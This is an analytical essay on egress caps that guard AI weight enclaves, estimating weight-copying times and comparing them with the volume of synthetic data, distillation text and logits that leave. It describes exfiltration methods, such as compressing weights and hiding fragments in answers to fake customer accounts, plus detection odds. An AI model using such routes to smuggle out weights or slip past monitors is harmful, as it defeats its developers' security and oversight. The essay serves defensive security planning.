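# Synthetic data and distillation outputs leaving a cluster that holds model weights

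## What does a cap on outbound data protect, and on what assumptions?

An egress cap limits how many bytes may leave a computer network in a given time. Security researchers have proposed such caps for the clusters that run the most capable AI models, and the AI company Anthropic has begun to use them. The caps are meant to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that, according to a 2024 RAND report on securing them, encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A frontier model's weights take up roughly a terabyte or more, so with a low enough cap, copying them out takes months or years, even for an intruder who controls every machine in the cluster.

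The cluster also produces text, some of which is used to train other models. This text carries part of the model's capabilities and must leave through the same capped connection as the weights would. A cap that keeps the weights in may therefore still let capabilities out, depending on how the text compares with the weights in size and value.

### Inside the enclave

A language model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about four characters, or roughly four bytes, in plain English. To write, it uses its weights to score every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called inference, needs the weights in memory, so the machines that answer questions must hold the weights a thief would want to steal.

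*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls an isolated network that holds the weights and the machines that compute with them a weight enclave. A company first cuts its whole research network off from the internet, then isolates the enclaves within it. Training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals happen in an enclave, which runs as little software as possible. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs there. The wider network runs lower-risk models and the research experiments that AI models carry out. The cap applies at the enclave's boundary, so data that crosses it has not reached the public but has entered the wider network, which has looser controls and may span several sites, including remote offices.

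Synthetic data is training data that a model writes or rewrites. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the text, probabilities or judgments of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Both practices are routine. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company listed permitted and forbidden uses of its models, generated synthetic prompts and answers of each kind, and used them to train the classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that staff use Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026, heavily for data generation, and that the company keeps some internal models for narrow jobs such as producing training data. All of this material has to cross the boundary of the teacher's enclave, but only if the student trains outside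 it.

### From file size to copying time

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. A parameter takes up two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. Developers often train a model at higher precision and run the finished model at lower precision to save memory, so the same model can exist as files of quite different sizes.

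Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show roughly how large models are. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion. The companies with the most closely guarded models don't publish parameter counts, but Anthropic refers to its "multi-terabyte model weights", which puts them at or above the top of this range.

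From the size of the file follows the time a thief needs:

time to copy in days = size of the weights in bytes ÷ bytes permitted per day

A defender can also use the same formula to set the cap, by dividing the size of the weights by the number of days a copy should take. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, so for a copy to take a year, the cap must be 1 TB ÷ 365, or about 2.7 GB a day. This example is illustrative and does not describe any laboratory's setting. I chose a year because it is a round number and long compared with the gap between one frontier model and the next. A cap of 2.7 GB a day averages about 32 kilobytes a second, which is tiny for a network. Without a cap, the same terabyte could leave over a 10-gigabit link in under 15 minutes.

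With the cap fixed at the reference value, the precision of the stored file matters a good deal:

| Bits per parameter | Kimi K2, size | Kimi K2, time to copy | DeepSeek-V3, size | DeepSeek-V3, time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 2 years | 1.34 TB | 16 months |
| 8 | 1 TB | 1 year | 0.67 TB | 8 months |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 6 months | 0.34 TB | 4 months |

An attacker can also compress weights well below their stored size, which shortens every estimate of this kind. Brown, Rivera and colleagues demonstrated such compression on small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

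Theft could also take longer than estimated, because the formula assumes the thief can use all of the permitted traffic, when legitimate outputs have to share the line. Brown and colleagues model an intruder who opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. Only some of the accounts belong to the thief, and only a fraction of the bits in each answer can carry hidden data without making it look odd. If he can use a tenth of the traffic, a theft estimated at one year would take ten. A cautious defender would not count on the extra time, since somebody with full control of the machines might be able to use more of the traffic.

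A cap on outbound data slows a theft, but the delay protects nothing unless someone is watching, and its benefit depends heavily on how likely they are to notice. Brown and colleagues assume the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any one day, so the chance of completing a *T*-day theft undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft that takes a month succeeds about 74% of the time, and one that takes a year succeeds under 3% of the time. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the year-long theft succeeds about 69% of the time. Keeping the daily chance fixed is a simplification that favors the defender, because slow transfers are probably harder to spot than fast ones.

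A cap on outbound data supplements monitoring by limiting how much can be stolen, even if the attack goes unrecognised. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the outputs of language models, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB of data, whatever method they used. Firewalls, passwords and intrusion alarms provide no such limit, because each can fail against a trick its designers did not foresee. The limit holds only if the meter counts every byte that leaves.

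### From a proposal to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt described the idea of capping uploads in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He claimed no great originality for it, and RAND had already described the general problem of defending weights. He argued that weights are so large that a company might be able to cap its uploads below the size of the model and still serve its customers. No practical limit on traffic would keep in smaller secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails.

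The cap works only if the total data the model has to send out over its working life is not much larger than the model itself. Greenblatt thought this likely for a company's best model, for two reasons. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer who wants the most capability for a given amount of computation trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. And if the model processed vastly more tokens in use than in training, the company would have done better to spend more on training. The number of tokens the model writes should therefore be within a few orders of magnitude of its number of parameters.

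Greenblatt tried the estimate on a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on earth, the output would be 8 × 10^14 tokens, which at four bytes each is 32 times the size of the weights. He proposed compressing the text using a weaker model available on both sides of the boundary, so that only the information that model fails to predict has to be sent. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the 8 billion books shrink to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

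The result depends on that compression rate. Fabien Roger tested the scheme with small models and got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt considered 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to be more predictable to the small one. At exactly 1 bit per token, the books and the weights are the same size, which leaves no margin. Greenblatt, who stresses that he is not a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply rule out any theft short of physical entry, and about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

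Redwood Research's post also contains much of the later architecture. Greenblatt imagined an inner data centre with the weights, an intermediate one where approved researchers work, and an outer one that deals with users, with a limit on the data passing outward at each step. To count every outgoing byte, he suggested a building with a single entrance and several independent meters on the outgoing fibre, built from different hardware so that one compromised part could not disable them all. The cable itself should be physically unable to carry data quickly. The defender must also allow for bits that an intruder encodes in the timing of messages, and must search people on their way out, because a limit on the cable does not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

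Anthropic put a first version of such a cap into service in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include more than 100 new security controls and aim to stop most attackers other than states. Most of the controls follow common practice in the security industry, but Anthropic described the egress bandwidth controls as more experimental and "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very hard to get the weights out before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. The benefit it could already report was that setting limits had required it to find out what was flowing out of its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the phrase "strong guarantees" in describing Anthropic's controls, which goes further than Anthropic's own account.

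In February 2026 Anthropic still put the controls first on its list of notable protections for weights. It claimed only that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". A stricter version would probably accompany isolated networks, which the company had named in 2025 as a possible later step. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to learn how much those practices would reduce productivity, and it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments in the near future.

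Thiergart and colleagues wrote the hard-limit version of the cap into the SL5 standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* introduces their group, the SL5 Task Force, which brings together laboratory decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip providers and security researchers. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. It is meant to protect against the most capable states, which could devote the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion to a single operation. The standard is a voluntary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) that adds guidance to an existing catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

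In control SC-7(10) of that catalogue, "Prevent Exfiltration", NIST asks an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test whether it does. Thiergart and colleagues turn this into a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, and they rely on it to hold when monitoring has missed the attack. They give no figure, leaving each organisation to work out its own from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Transfers too large for the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, a second route out that the organisation must guard by other means.

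### How large the outputs are, and what is worth stealing

A cap has to be wide enough for the outputs that the enclave must send and narrow enough that the weights take the chosen time to copy. Write *W* for the size of the weights, *T* for the number of days the copy should take, *O* for the outputs that must leave each day, and *C* for the cap. Then

*O* ≤ *C* ≤ *W* / *T*

and a suitable *C* exists only if *O* × *T* is no larger than *W*. Over the whole period, in other words, the necessary outputs must add up to no more than the weights. In the reference case that means at most 1 TB in a year.

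The protection rests on two assumptions. The first, which Thiergart and colleagues state in SC-7(10), is that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where that is false, they call for other controls. An organisation can lower its required output, *O*, by sending less or by moving data-intensive systems into the enclave, as the standard advises, and text generally compresses better than weights do. But the condition gets harder to meet as the model gets smaller. For a model of 100 billion parameters at 8 bits, a year's delay requires a cap of about 270 MB a day, and companies tend to build models of that kind to generate a lot of text cheaply. In Redwood Research's proposal, Greenblatt expected upload limits to be less effective or more costly for a company's weaker models.

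The second assumption is that the weights are what needs protecting. Anthropic's Level 3 security standard deliberately focuses on them. A thief who has the weights can run the model on his own machines, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic considered such unrestricted access central to the misuse it feared. Other parts of its security programme cover its other intellectual property.

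However, a cap restricts data by size, regardless of its value. A student model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 7 GB and could leave under the reference cap in less than three days. Greenblatt considered an intruder who distils the large model into a small one inside the data centre and steals the small one. He thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed because it would occupy many processors for a long time. His argument is reasonable for intruders, but it doesn't apply to the student models and training sets that a company makes in its ordinary work and deliberately sends out of the enclave.

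Partial copies of outputs are also likely to be more useful to a thief than partial copies of weights. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a set of weights is far less valuable than the whole. Greenblatt suggested widening the gap by shuffling the order of the model's neurons at intervals, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes it harder to fit together pieces copied at different times. If the defenders catch someone who has been copying weights for six months, he probably has little he can use. But the first tenth of a training set is already a smaller training set, and somebody can start to use it as soon as it arrives. The cap therefore gives defenders a year to stop a theft of weights, but no comparable period for outputs.

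In their threat model, Thiergart and colleagues list the assets to protect as the weights, the research software, and outputs "which could be used to distill or reverse engineer". But they set the limit in SC-7(10) to make stealing the weights infeasible, and their calculation does not consider how much a student model could learn from 2.7 GB of a teacher model's text.

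## How large is the text a teacher model writes, compared with its weights?

Under the reference cap of 2.7 GB a day, an enclave can send out about 685 million tokens of plain English daily, or 250 billion in the year it takes to copy the weights. Some synthetic-data jobs would use a small part of that yearly allowance, and others would need thirty times as much, depending mainly on which stage of training the text is for. In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

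### From seed documents to training data

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretraining job in enough detail to follow the text from start to finish. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains and publishes language models, started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed duplicate pages and sorted the rest by quality with small classifier models. They used the best and worst pages as seeds, the documents the teacher works from, and skipped the medium-quality pages for lack of time and computing power.

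The teacher was Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Su and colleagues split each page into passages because the teacher tended to leave out details from longer ones. The maximum passage length ranged from 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the task. The teacher rewrote the low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It wrote five versions of the high-quality pages: one in Wikipedia style, a set of questions and answers, a condensed text, an extract of the knowledge in the passage, and a list of facts.

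Su and colleagues then removed incomplete results, results under 50 tokens, and stock openings that introduced the teacher's paraphrase. The text from poor pages shrank from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion, while the text from good pages grew from 451 billion to 1.54 trillion. At four bytes per token, the job read about 3.4 TB of text and wrote about 7.5 TB.

If the teacher had been in a weight enclave, only the 7.5 TB would have counted against the egress cap, since seeds travel inward. Some of that 7.5 TB would not have needed to leave. In the question-and-answer version, which came to 499.5 billion tokens, Su and colleagues attached the new questions to the end of the original passage. If nearly all of the 451 billion source tokens survived the cutting, only about 50 billion tokens in this version are new. A company with a copy of the web pages outside the enclave could send out only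 the questions and reattach them there, which would reduce the egress by up to 1.8 TB.

Many pipelines also remove duplicates from the teacher's output, because models repeat themselves. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) checked 10,000 rewritten documents from each of several small models and found that 7,619 of those from a Qwen 3 model opened with the same word. Documents with the same opening can still differ, but a student model learns less from a set this uniform than from a more varied set of the same size.

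The last step is packing, which joins documents end to end into sequences of the student's training length. Packing doesn't change the text's size much, and it can be done wherever the student is. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that tokenized and packed the documents during training, so the files that reached the training cluster contained ordinary text.

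### Rejecting samples on either side of the boundary

If developers reject weak samples inside the enclave, only the accepted ones use up the cap. If they do it outside, everything the teacher wrote has to leave first. Write *S* for the size of the finished set and *k* for the share of the teacher's text that survives. Then

outbound volume = *S* with filtering inside, or *S* / *k* with filtering outside

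*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's reports on two later models, give the share kept in several jobs:

| Job | Source | Share kept | Outbound volume per 100 GB of finished data, filtering outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quality check on web data | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 89% | 112 GB |
| Translated safety conversations | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 85–90% | 111–118 GB |
| Graduate-level science questions | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 48% | 209 GB |
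| Formal mathematical proofs | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 33% | 307 GB |

Except for the web data, these shares are based on the number of examples, not bytes, so the volumes are accurate only if rejected examples are about as long as accepted ones. The share for proofs is also too high because it leaves out attempts that failed the compiler's check. NVIDIA's teacher made up to four independent attempts at each of 550,000 statements, with rounds of self-correction. NVIDIA then picked the final 300,000 examples from the 920,000 proofs that passed.

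NVIDIA ordered the seed documents for the science questions so that a cutoff at any point would still cover a wide range of topics. The teacher wrote questions and answers for the first 9 million documents, but NVIDIA used only the first 4.5 million and ended up with 4.3 million examples. A company that discarded half the output inside the enclave would halve the traffic leaving it. Choosing better seeds would not reduce the traffic further, but it would waste less of the teacher's time.

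Developers sometimes don't know which text they want to reject until training has begun. NVIDIA had already started training Nemotron 3 Nano when it noticed that dull translated pages, such as advertisements and small talk, were scoring high on quality. It ran the last quality check on the version of the text it released to the public, after using the unfiltered text in its own training run.

Repairing weak samples also raises the share kept. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates English documents into twelve Indian languages. The pipeline rewrites any translation that fails its quality check, checks it again, and discards it only if it fails a second time. All of this takes computation but adds no traffic if it happens where the teacher is.

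Code is harder to filter inside an enclave. For the Nemotron 3 Ultra data, the teachers wrote several candidate programs for each task on NVIDIA's chips. The developers compiled every candidate, tested it for correctness, timed it, and kept the fastest. But to keep the enclave simple, the draft SL5 standard allows only tested and signed programs in it, which excludes freshly written candidates. A company would have to build a sealed test environment within the enclave, or send out every candidate and test it elsewhere. Sending out eight candidates per task would make the outbound volume about eight times the size of the finished set, which conflicts with the rule that keeps the enclave's traffic low.

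### From tokens to bytes

size in bytes = number of tokens × bytes per token

Four bytes per token is a fair average, though it varies by type of text. Sirovatka and colleagues compared five tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. English web text took 4.6 to 4.8 bytes per token, and reasoning traces took 3.5 to 3.7. A trillion tokens would therefore take up about 4.7 TB for English web text and about 3.6 TB for reasoning traces. Chinese web text had 1.3 to 1.5 characters per token, and the usual encoding stores most Chinese characters in three bytes, so it also takes roughly four bytes per token or a little more. These sizes are for uncompressed text.

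Published token counts are an imprecise guide to how much text has to be sent. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) warns that counts from different tokenizers are only roughly comparable. Its totals also include repeats, because the developers trained on the best pages and the synthetic text several times. Repeated text has to be sent only once, so a training run's token count can be well above the number of tokens sent.

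By the same conversion, a teacher's text takes up more space than its weights, stored at 8 bits per parameter, once the teacher has written more than one token for every four parameters. That threshold is 3 billion tokens for Mistral NeMo and 250 billion for the reference model, which has a trillion parameters.

### Pretraining corpora and their teachers

The largest documented synthetic corpus was generated for Trinity Large, Arcee AI's open model with 400 billion parameters. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion tokens for it: about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 800 billion of code. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA applied the five kinds of rewriting from the Nemotron-CC job to pages of the next lower quality and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA also lists about 3 trillion synthetic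 tokens in a 6.6-trillion-token release from 2025.

Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens. Most of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They compare FinePhrase with two earlier open corpora, REWIRE and Cosmopedia, and with SYNTH, which the company PleIAs and its university partners present in *It's All Training* (2026).

| Corpus | Source | Tokens | Size | Teacher and its weights at 8 bits | Text ÷ weights |
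|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, synthetic part | Sirovatka and colleagues | over 8 trillion | over 32 TB | not named | unknown |
| 2025 release, synthetic part | NVIDIA | 3.0 trillion | 12 TB | several | not calculated |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, rewritten pages | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2.1 trillion | 8.4 TB | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 GB | 280 |
| Nemotron-CC, synthetic part | Su and colleagues | 1.87 trillion | 7.5 TB | Mistral NeMo, 12 GB | 620 |
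| FinePhrase | Niklaus and colleagues | 486 billion | 1.9 TB | SmolLM2, 1.7 GB | 1,100 |
| REWIRE | Niklaus and colleagues | 400 billion | 1.6 TB | Llama 3.3, 70 GB | 23 |
| SYNTH | *It's All Training* | 80 billion | 320 GB | small fine-tuned models | not calculated |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, science questions | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 31.7 billion | 127 GB | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 235 GB | 0.5 |
| Cosmopedia | Niklaus and colleagues | 25 billion | 100 GB | Mixtral 8x7B, 47 GB | 2 |

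Each text size is the token count multiplied by four bytes. The reference weights take up 1 TB, so a size in terabytes is also a multiple of those weights. Some teachers use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the table counts all of them because a thief would have to copy the whole model.

Niklaus and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4 among several recent models whose pretraining included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. *It's All Training* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi models among those that rely on rewritten text.

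The largest corpora in the table with a known teacher come from small teachers. When a teacher rewrites text, the source page supplies the facts, so the teacher needs a good command of language but little knowledge of its own. Su and colleagues give this as their reason for using a fairly light model. Niklaus and colleagues tested the idea by having Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, rewrite the same web text as math problems, then training a 1.2-billion-parameter student on each version. Across twelve benchmarks, the student averaged 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter teacher and 14.8 with the 27-billion-parameter teacher. Larger students, of up to 6.2 billion parameters, gained little from teachers above 1 billion parameters.

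Computing time supports the same conclusion. Generating REWIRE's text with a 70-billion-parameter teacher took about 352,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that run these models), while FinePhrase took about 14,700 hours for a somewhat larger corpus.

If the closed laboratories work like this, much of the text their models rewrite would never be subject to an egress cap. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is hardly worth protecting, and it could run outside the enclave, next to the student models trained on its output. A frontier model might have to write very little. For SYNTH, PleIAs used one only to write examples, then trained two small models on them. The small models turned about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia and similar text into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. If the frontier model were in an enclave, only the first examples would have to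 leave, and the other 320 GB would be generated outside.

These results should be treated with caution because none of the experiments used a teacher near frontier size. Niklaus and colleagues tested only rewriting, with short training runs and English benchmarks. Even there, one elaborate prompt, which asks the model to plan before it writes, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter teacher than with a smaller one. The REWIRE paper argued that good rewriting requires a large model.

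A strong teacher matters more when the text must contain something the source lacks, such as a worked solution to a hard problem. For its science questions, NVIDIA switched to a 235-billion-parameter teacher that reasons before it answers, and produced 127 GB of text, about half the size of the teacher. Reasoning data can be much larger. Hugging Face reports that the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion reasoning tokens for its GLM-4.5 models. That is about 1.8 TB at the measured rate for reasoning, nearly twice the size of the reference weights. The token count is second-hand, but if it is right, text that needs a capable teacher can also be too large for a tight cap.

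Producing text on this scale doesn't take many machines. The reference cap is about 28.5 million tokens an hour, and a single GPU running FinePhrase's small teacher wrote 33 million an hour. REWIRE's larger teacher wrote about 1.1 million per GPU-hour, so 26 GPUs would have been enough to reach the cap. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale*, a project to build an open "factory" for synthetic data, has 4.56 million node-hours on a European public supercomputer for the year from March 2026. If all of that time went into writing, even one GPU per node at REWIRE's slower rate would produce about 5 trillion tokens, or 20 TB.

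A company can avoid sending out bulky text by training the student inside the enclave and sending out the trained model instead, though the enclave would then have to host the training as well. The largest conventional model that PleIAs trained on SYNTH has 594 million parameters and takes up about 0.6 GB at 8 bits per parameter, roughly 1/500 the size of the corpus.

### Post-training sets

Post-training sets are usually much smaller than pretraining corpora, but a complete one can still take up hundreds of gigabytes. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano for 13,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a student learns to imitate example answers. Each step used 64 packed sequences of 256,000 tokens, for a total of at most 215 billion tokens (about 860 GB). That is under 1% of the 25 trillion tokens used in the model's pretraining. The same stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550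 billion parameters, covered about 70 billion tokens (280 GB).

Both figures are upper limits on what a teacher had to write for these runs. They include the users' questions, the padding at the ends of sequences, and repeats, since NVIDIA trained on the smaller sets many times. Both sets also combine many separate jobs with different teachers. The material for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes 3.5 million solutions to programming problems, 3.7 million to mathematical problems, about 135,000 conversations on safety and about 100,000 examples of chip programming. A company improving a student at one kind of task would need to send only the part for that task.

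Nemotron 3 Nano's blend contained over 18 million samples, so they averaged at most about 12,000 tokens each. At that length, the 100,000 examples of chip programming would total 1.2 billion tokens, or just under 5 GB. A set of 4 billion tokens would hold about 330,000 samples of that length.

The contrast with pretraining is easiest to see in round numbers:

- 1 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB, or four times the reference weights
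- 4 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 16 GB, or 1.6% of the reference weights

Under the same cap, the larger set would take four years to leave the cluster and the smaller one would take six days. The size of a model's output is therefore a poor guide to whether a cap constrains it, unless one also knows what the output is for.

Some useful outputs are smaller still. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had two large models, one of them NVIDIA's own with 340 billion parameters, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained two small classifiers on the scores and used these together with a third to sort the whole archive. The large models' scores helped shape a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, but at one byte per score, less than 1 MB would have had to leave an enclave.

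### Recordings of agents, images and sound

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA collected about 370,000 conversations in which a teacher model typed commands into a live terminal and reacted to the results. At 12,000 tokens each, the average for Nemotron 3 Nano, these would total 4.4 billion tokens, or about 18 GB. Agents' sessions can be much longer than that average, so the true total may be several times larger.

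The teacher writes only part of such a recording, and the rest is terminal output. If the terminal is outside the enclave, its output never has to cross the boundary, but the teacher's commands must cross one by one while the session is running. NVIDIA rejected recordings of software repairs in which the teacher alternated between edits and tests without making progress, or spent most of its time reading files. These failures can't be detected until well into a session, when much of the teacher's text has already left the enclave.

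Images and sound take up far more room than text. An uncompressed color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 3 bytes per pixel, or about 3.1 MB, as much as nearly 800,000 tokens of text. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and 2 bytes per sample needs 32 kilobytes a second, so a single stream of it would use the entire reference cap. Common file formats shrink both, often by a factor of ten or more, but a company that generates pictures or speech for training would still reach a cap much sooner than one that generates text.

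### What the closed laboratories do not publish

Nearly all of these figures come from developers who publish their data or models. Anyone can download most of the teacher models they name, so nobody had a reason to limit outgoing traffic. According to *It's All Training*, many frontier laboratories have begun to build internal datasets with their best models, and none of these datasets are public. Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens of data its staff generate with Claude.

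Large corpora do move between organisations. DatologyAI prepared the data for Trinity Large, which was trained on clusters managed by another company, Prime Intellect. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model for which about 70% of the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from NVIDIA's published collections. That share is about 35 TB of text, although much of it is web pages and code that no model wrote.

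How much of this carries over to a closed laboratory depends on where the students train and how much of the synthetic text comes from the guarded model rather than from smaller models outside the enclave. Outsiders can't see either. A laboratory that has its best model write a trillion tokens of reasoning for students at another site needs to move nearly 4 TB. If that model writes only a few billion tokens of examples and small models write most of the text, the laboratory needs to move a few tens of gigabytes. Anthropic has studied its own outbound traffic, so it presumably has a fair idea of which case applies to it, but its public account gives no volumes.

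## How much more leaves when the teacher sends probabilities instead of text?

A teacher's text records only the tokens the teacher picked. A student can also learn from logits, the teacher's scores for all the tokens it could have picked. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the logits for one token take up 256 kilobytes, 64,000 times as much as the token's text. Developers rarely keep all of them. They can cut the data to a few dozen bytes per token, and one training method needs only a single score per token.

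### What a student learns from the tokens the teacher did not pick

A model turns its logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and argued that the probabilities of wrong answers hold much of what a model has learned. For example, an image classifier may assign a very low probability to a picture of a BMW showing a garbage truck, but it will assign a far lower one to the picture showing a carrot.

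Suppose a text begins "For breakfast she had a bowl of" and only four tokens can follow:

| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| porridge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| cereal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| soup | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If the teacher picks "porridge" and sends only that word, the two students look equally good, since both gave it a probability of 0.60. The full distribution separates them. The usual distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's probabilities *p*:

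KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Student A's four terms are 0, 0.330, −0.009 and −0.030, which add up to a loss of 0.29. Student B's loss is only 0.04, and a perfect copy of the teacher would score zero. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives an equivalent loss function for Google's smaller open models and notes that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5, a closed model.

Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to *p* − *q*. With the full distribution, student A's logit for "cereal" rises by 0.20 units and its logit for "gravel" falls by 0.19. With the text alone, the target is 1 for "porridge" and 0 for everything else, so the logit for "cereal" falls by 0.10, which is the wrong direction.

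Such errors would cancel out if the teacher continued the same text many times, because it would pick "cereal" three times in ten. But a long passage rarely occurs twice in a training set, so the student usually gets one noisy sample for each context. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that ordinary training on a teacher's text uses a one-sample estimate of the full loss.

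Hinton and colleagues found a large effect in speech recognition. A model trained on all their data classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. A model of the same design trained on 3% of the data reached only 44.5%, but it reached 57.0% when it learned from the first model's probabilities on that 3%. The probabilities carried over knowledge of examples the second model never saw. Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to read handwritten digits from a larger network's probabilities, leaving out every 3. After they adjusted one number in the small network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

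### Cutting the list down

At 256 kilobytes per token, the full logits for a billion tokens take up 256 TB, while the text takes up 4 GB. Sending those logits out under the reference cap would take 256 years, because the cap allows the logits for only about 10,700 tokens a day, roughly a tenth of a short book. The logits for 3.9 million tokens are as large as the reference weights.

Storage is a problem for developers even without a cap. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing Llama 3's full probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes, which works out to one byte per probability. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) calls storage the biggest problem with offline distillation, in which developers save the teacher's scores and train the student on them later.

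The simplest remedy is to keep only the *k* most likely tokens at each position. Each entry needs three bytes to identify the token and two for its score, so the top 256 take 1,280 bytes per position, or about 1.3 TB for a billion tokens of text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* kept 600 entries per position. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) kept 100 and cites Google's Gemma reports as using a few hundred.

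A truncated list misleads the student about the tokens it leaves out. If the teacher in the breakfast example sends only its two likeliest tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, "porridge" rises to 0.67 and "cereal" to 0.33, and the student gets no information about soup or gravel. Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect on students with 300 million parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. The students' prediction loss on web text was 2.81 without a teacher and 2.75 with the full distribution. With the 12 likeliest tokens it was 2.87, worse than with no teacher, and even the 300 likeliest closed only 77% of the gap between no teacher and the full distribution.

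Their alternative is to draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and record how often each one comes up. In 50 draws, the teacher in the example would produce "porridge" about 30 times, "cereal" 15 times, and "soup" four or five times, while "gravel" would appear about once in every two sets of 50. Any one set of counts is rough, but the counts are right on average, so the errors cancel out over training. With a real vocabulary, 50 draws gave about 12 different tokens. Each takes three bytes, with 17 bits for its identity and 7 for its count, so the total is about 36 bytes.

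Students trained on these 12 entries reached a loss of 2.75, the same as students trained on the full distribution, and so did students trained on five. Anshumann and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens of web text, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher. The student averaged 57.5 on a set of benchmarks, the same as with full distillation, compared with 55.6 without a teacher. At 36 bytes per token, 3.6 TB of entries would have to leave an enclave even if the web pages were already outside it. That is a lot of traffic for a gain of about two points, although the gain might be larger with a stronger teacher or a larger student.

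Researchers disagree about how much harm truncation does. Ryskulov and colleagues found that a student trained on the teacher's 100 most likely tokens had almost the same training loss as one trained with a live teacher. However, their student was a compressed version of the teacher, so it probably had less to learn than a model trained from scratch. Training loss is also a poor measure of how well a student performs on tasks.

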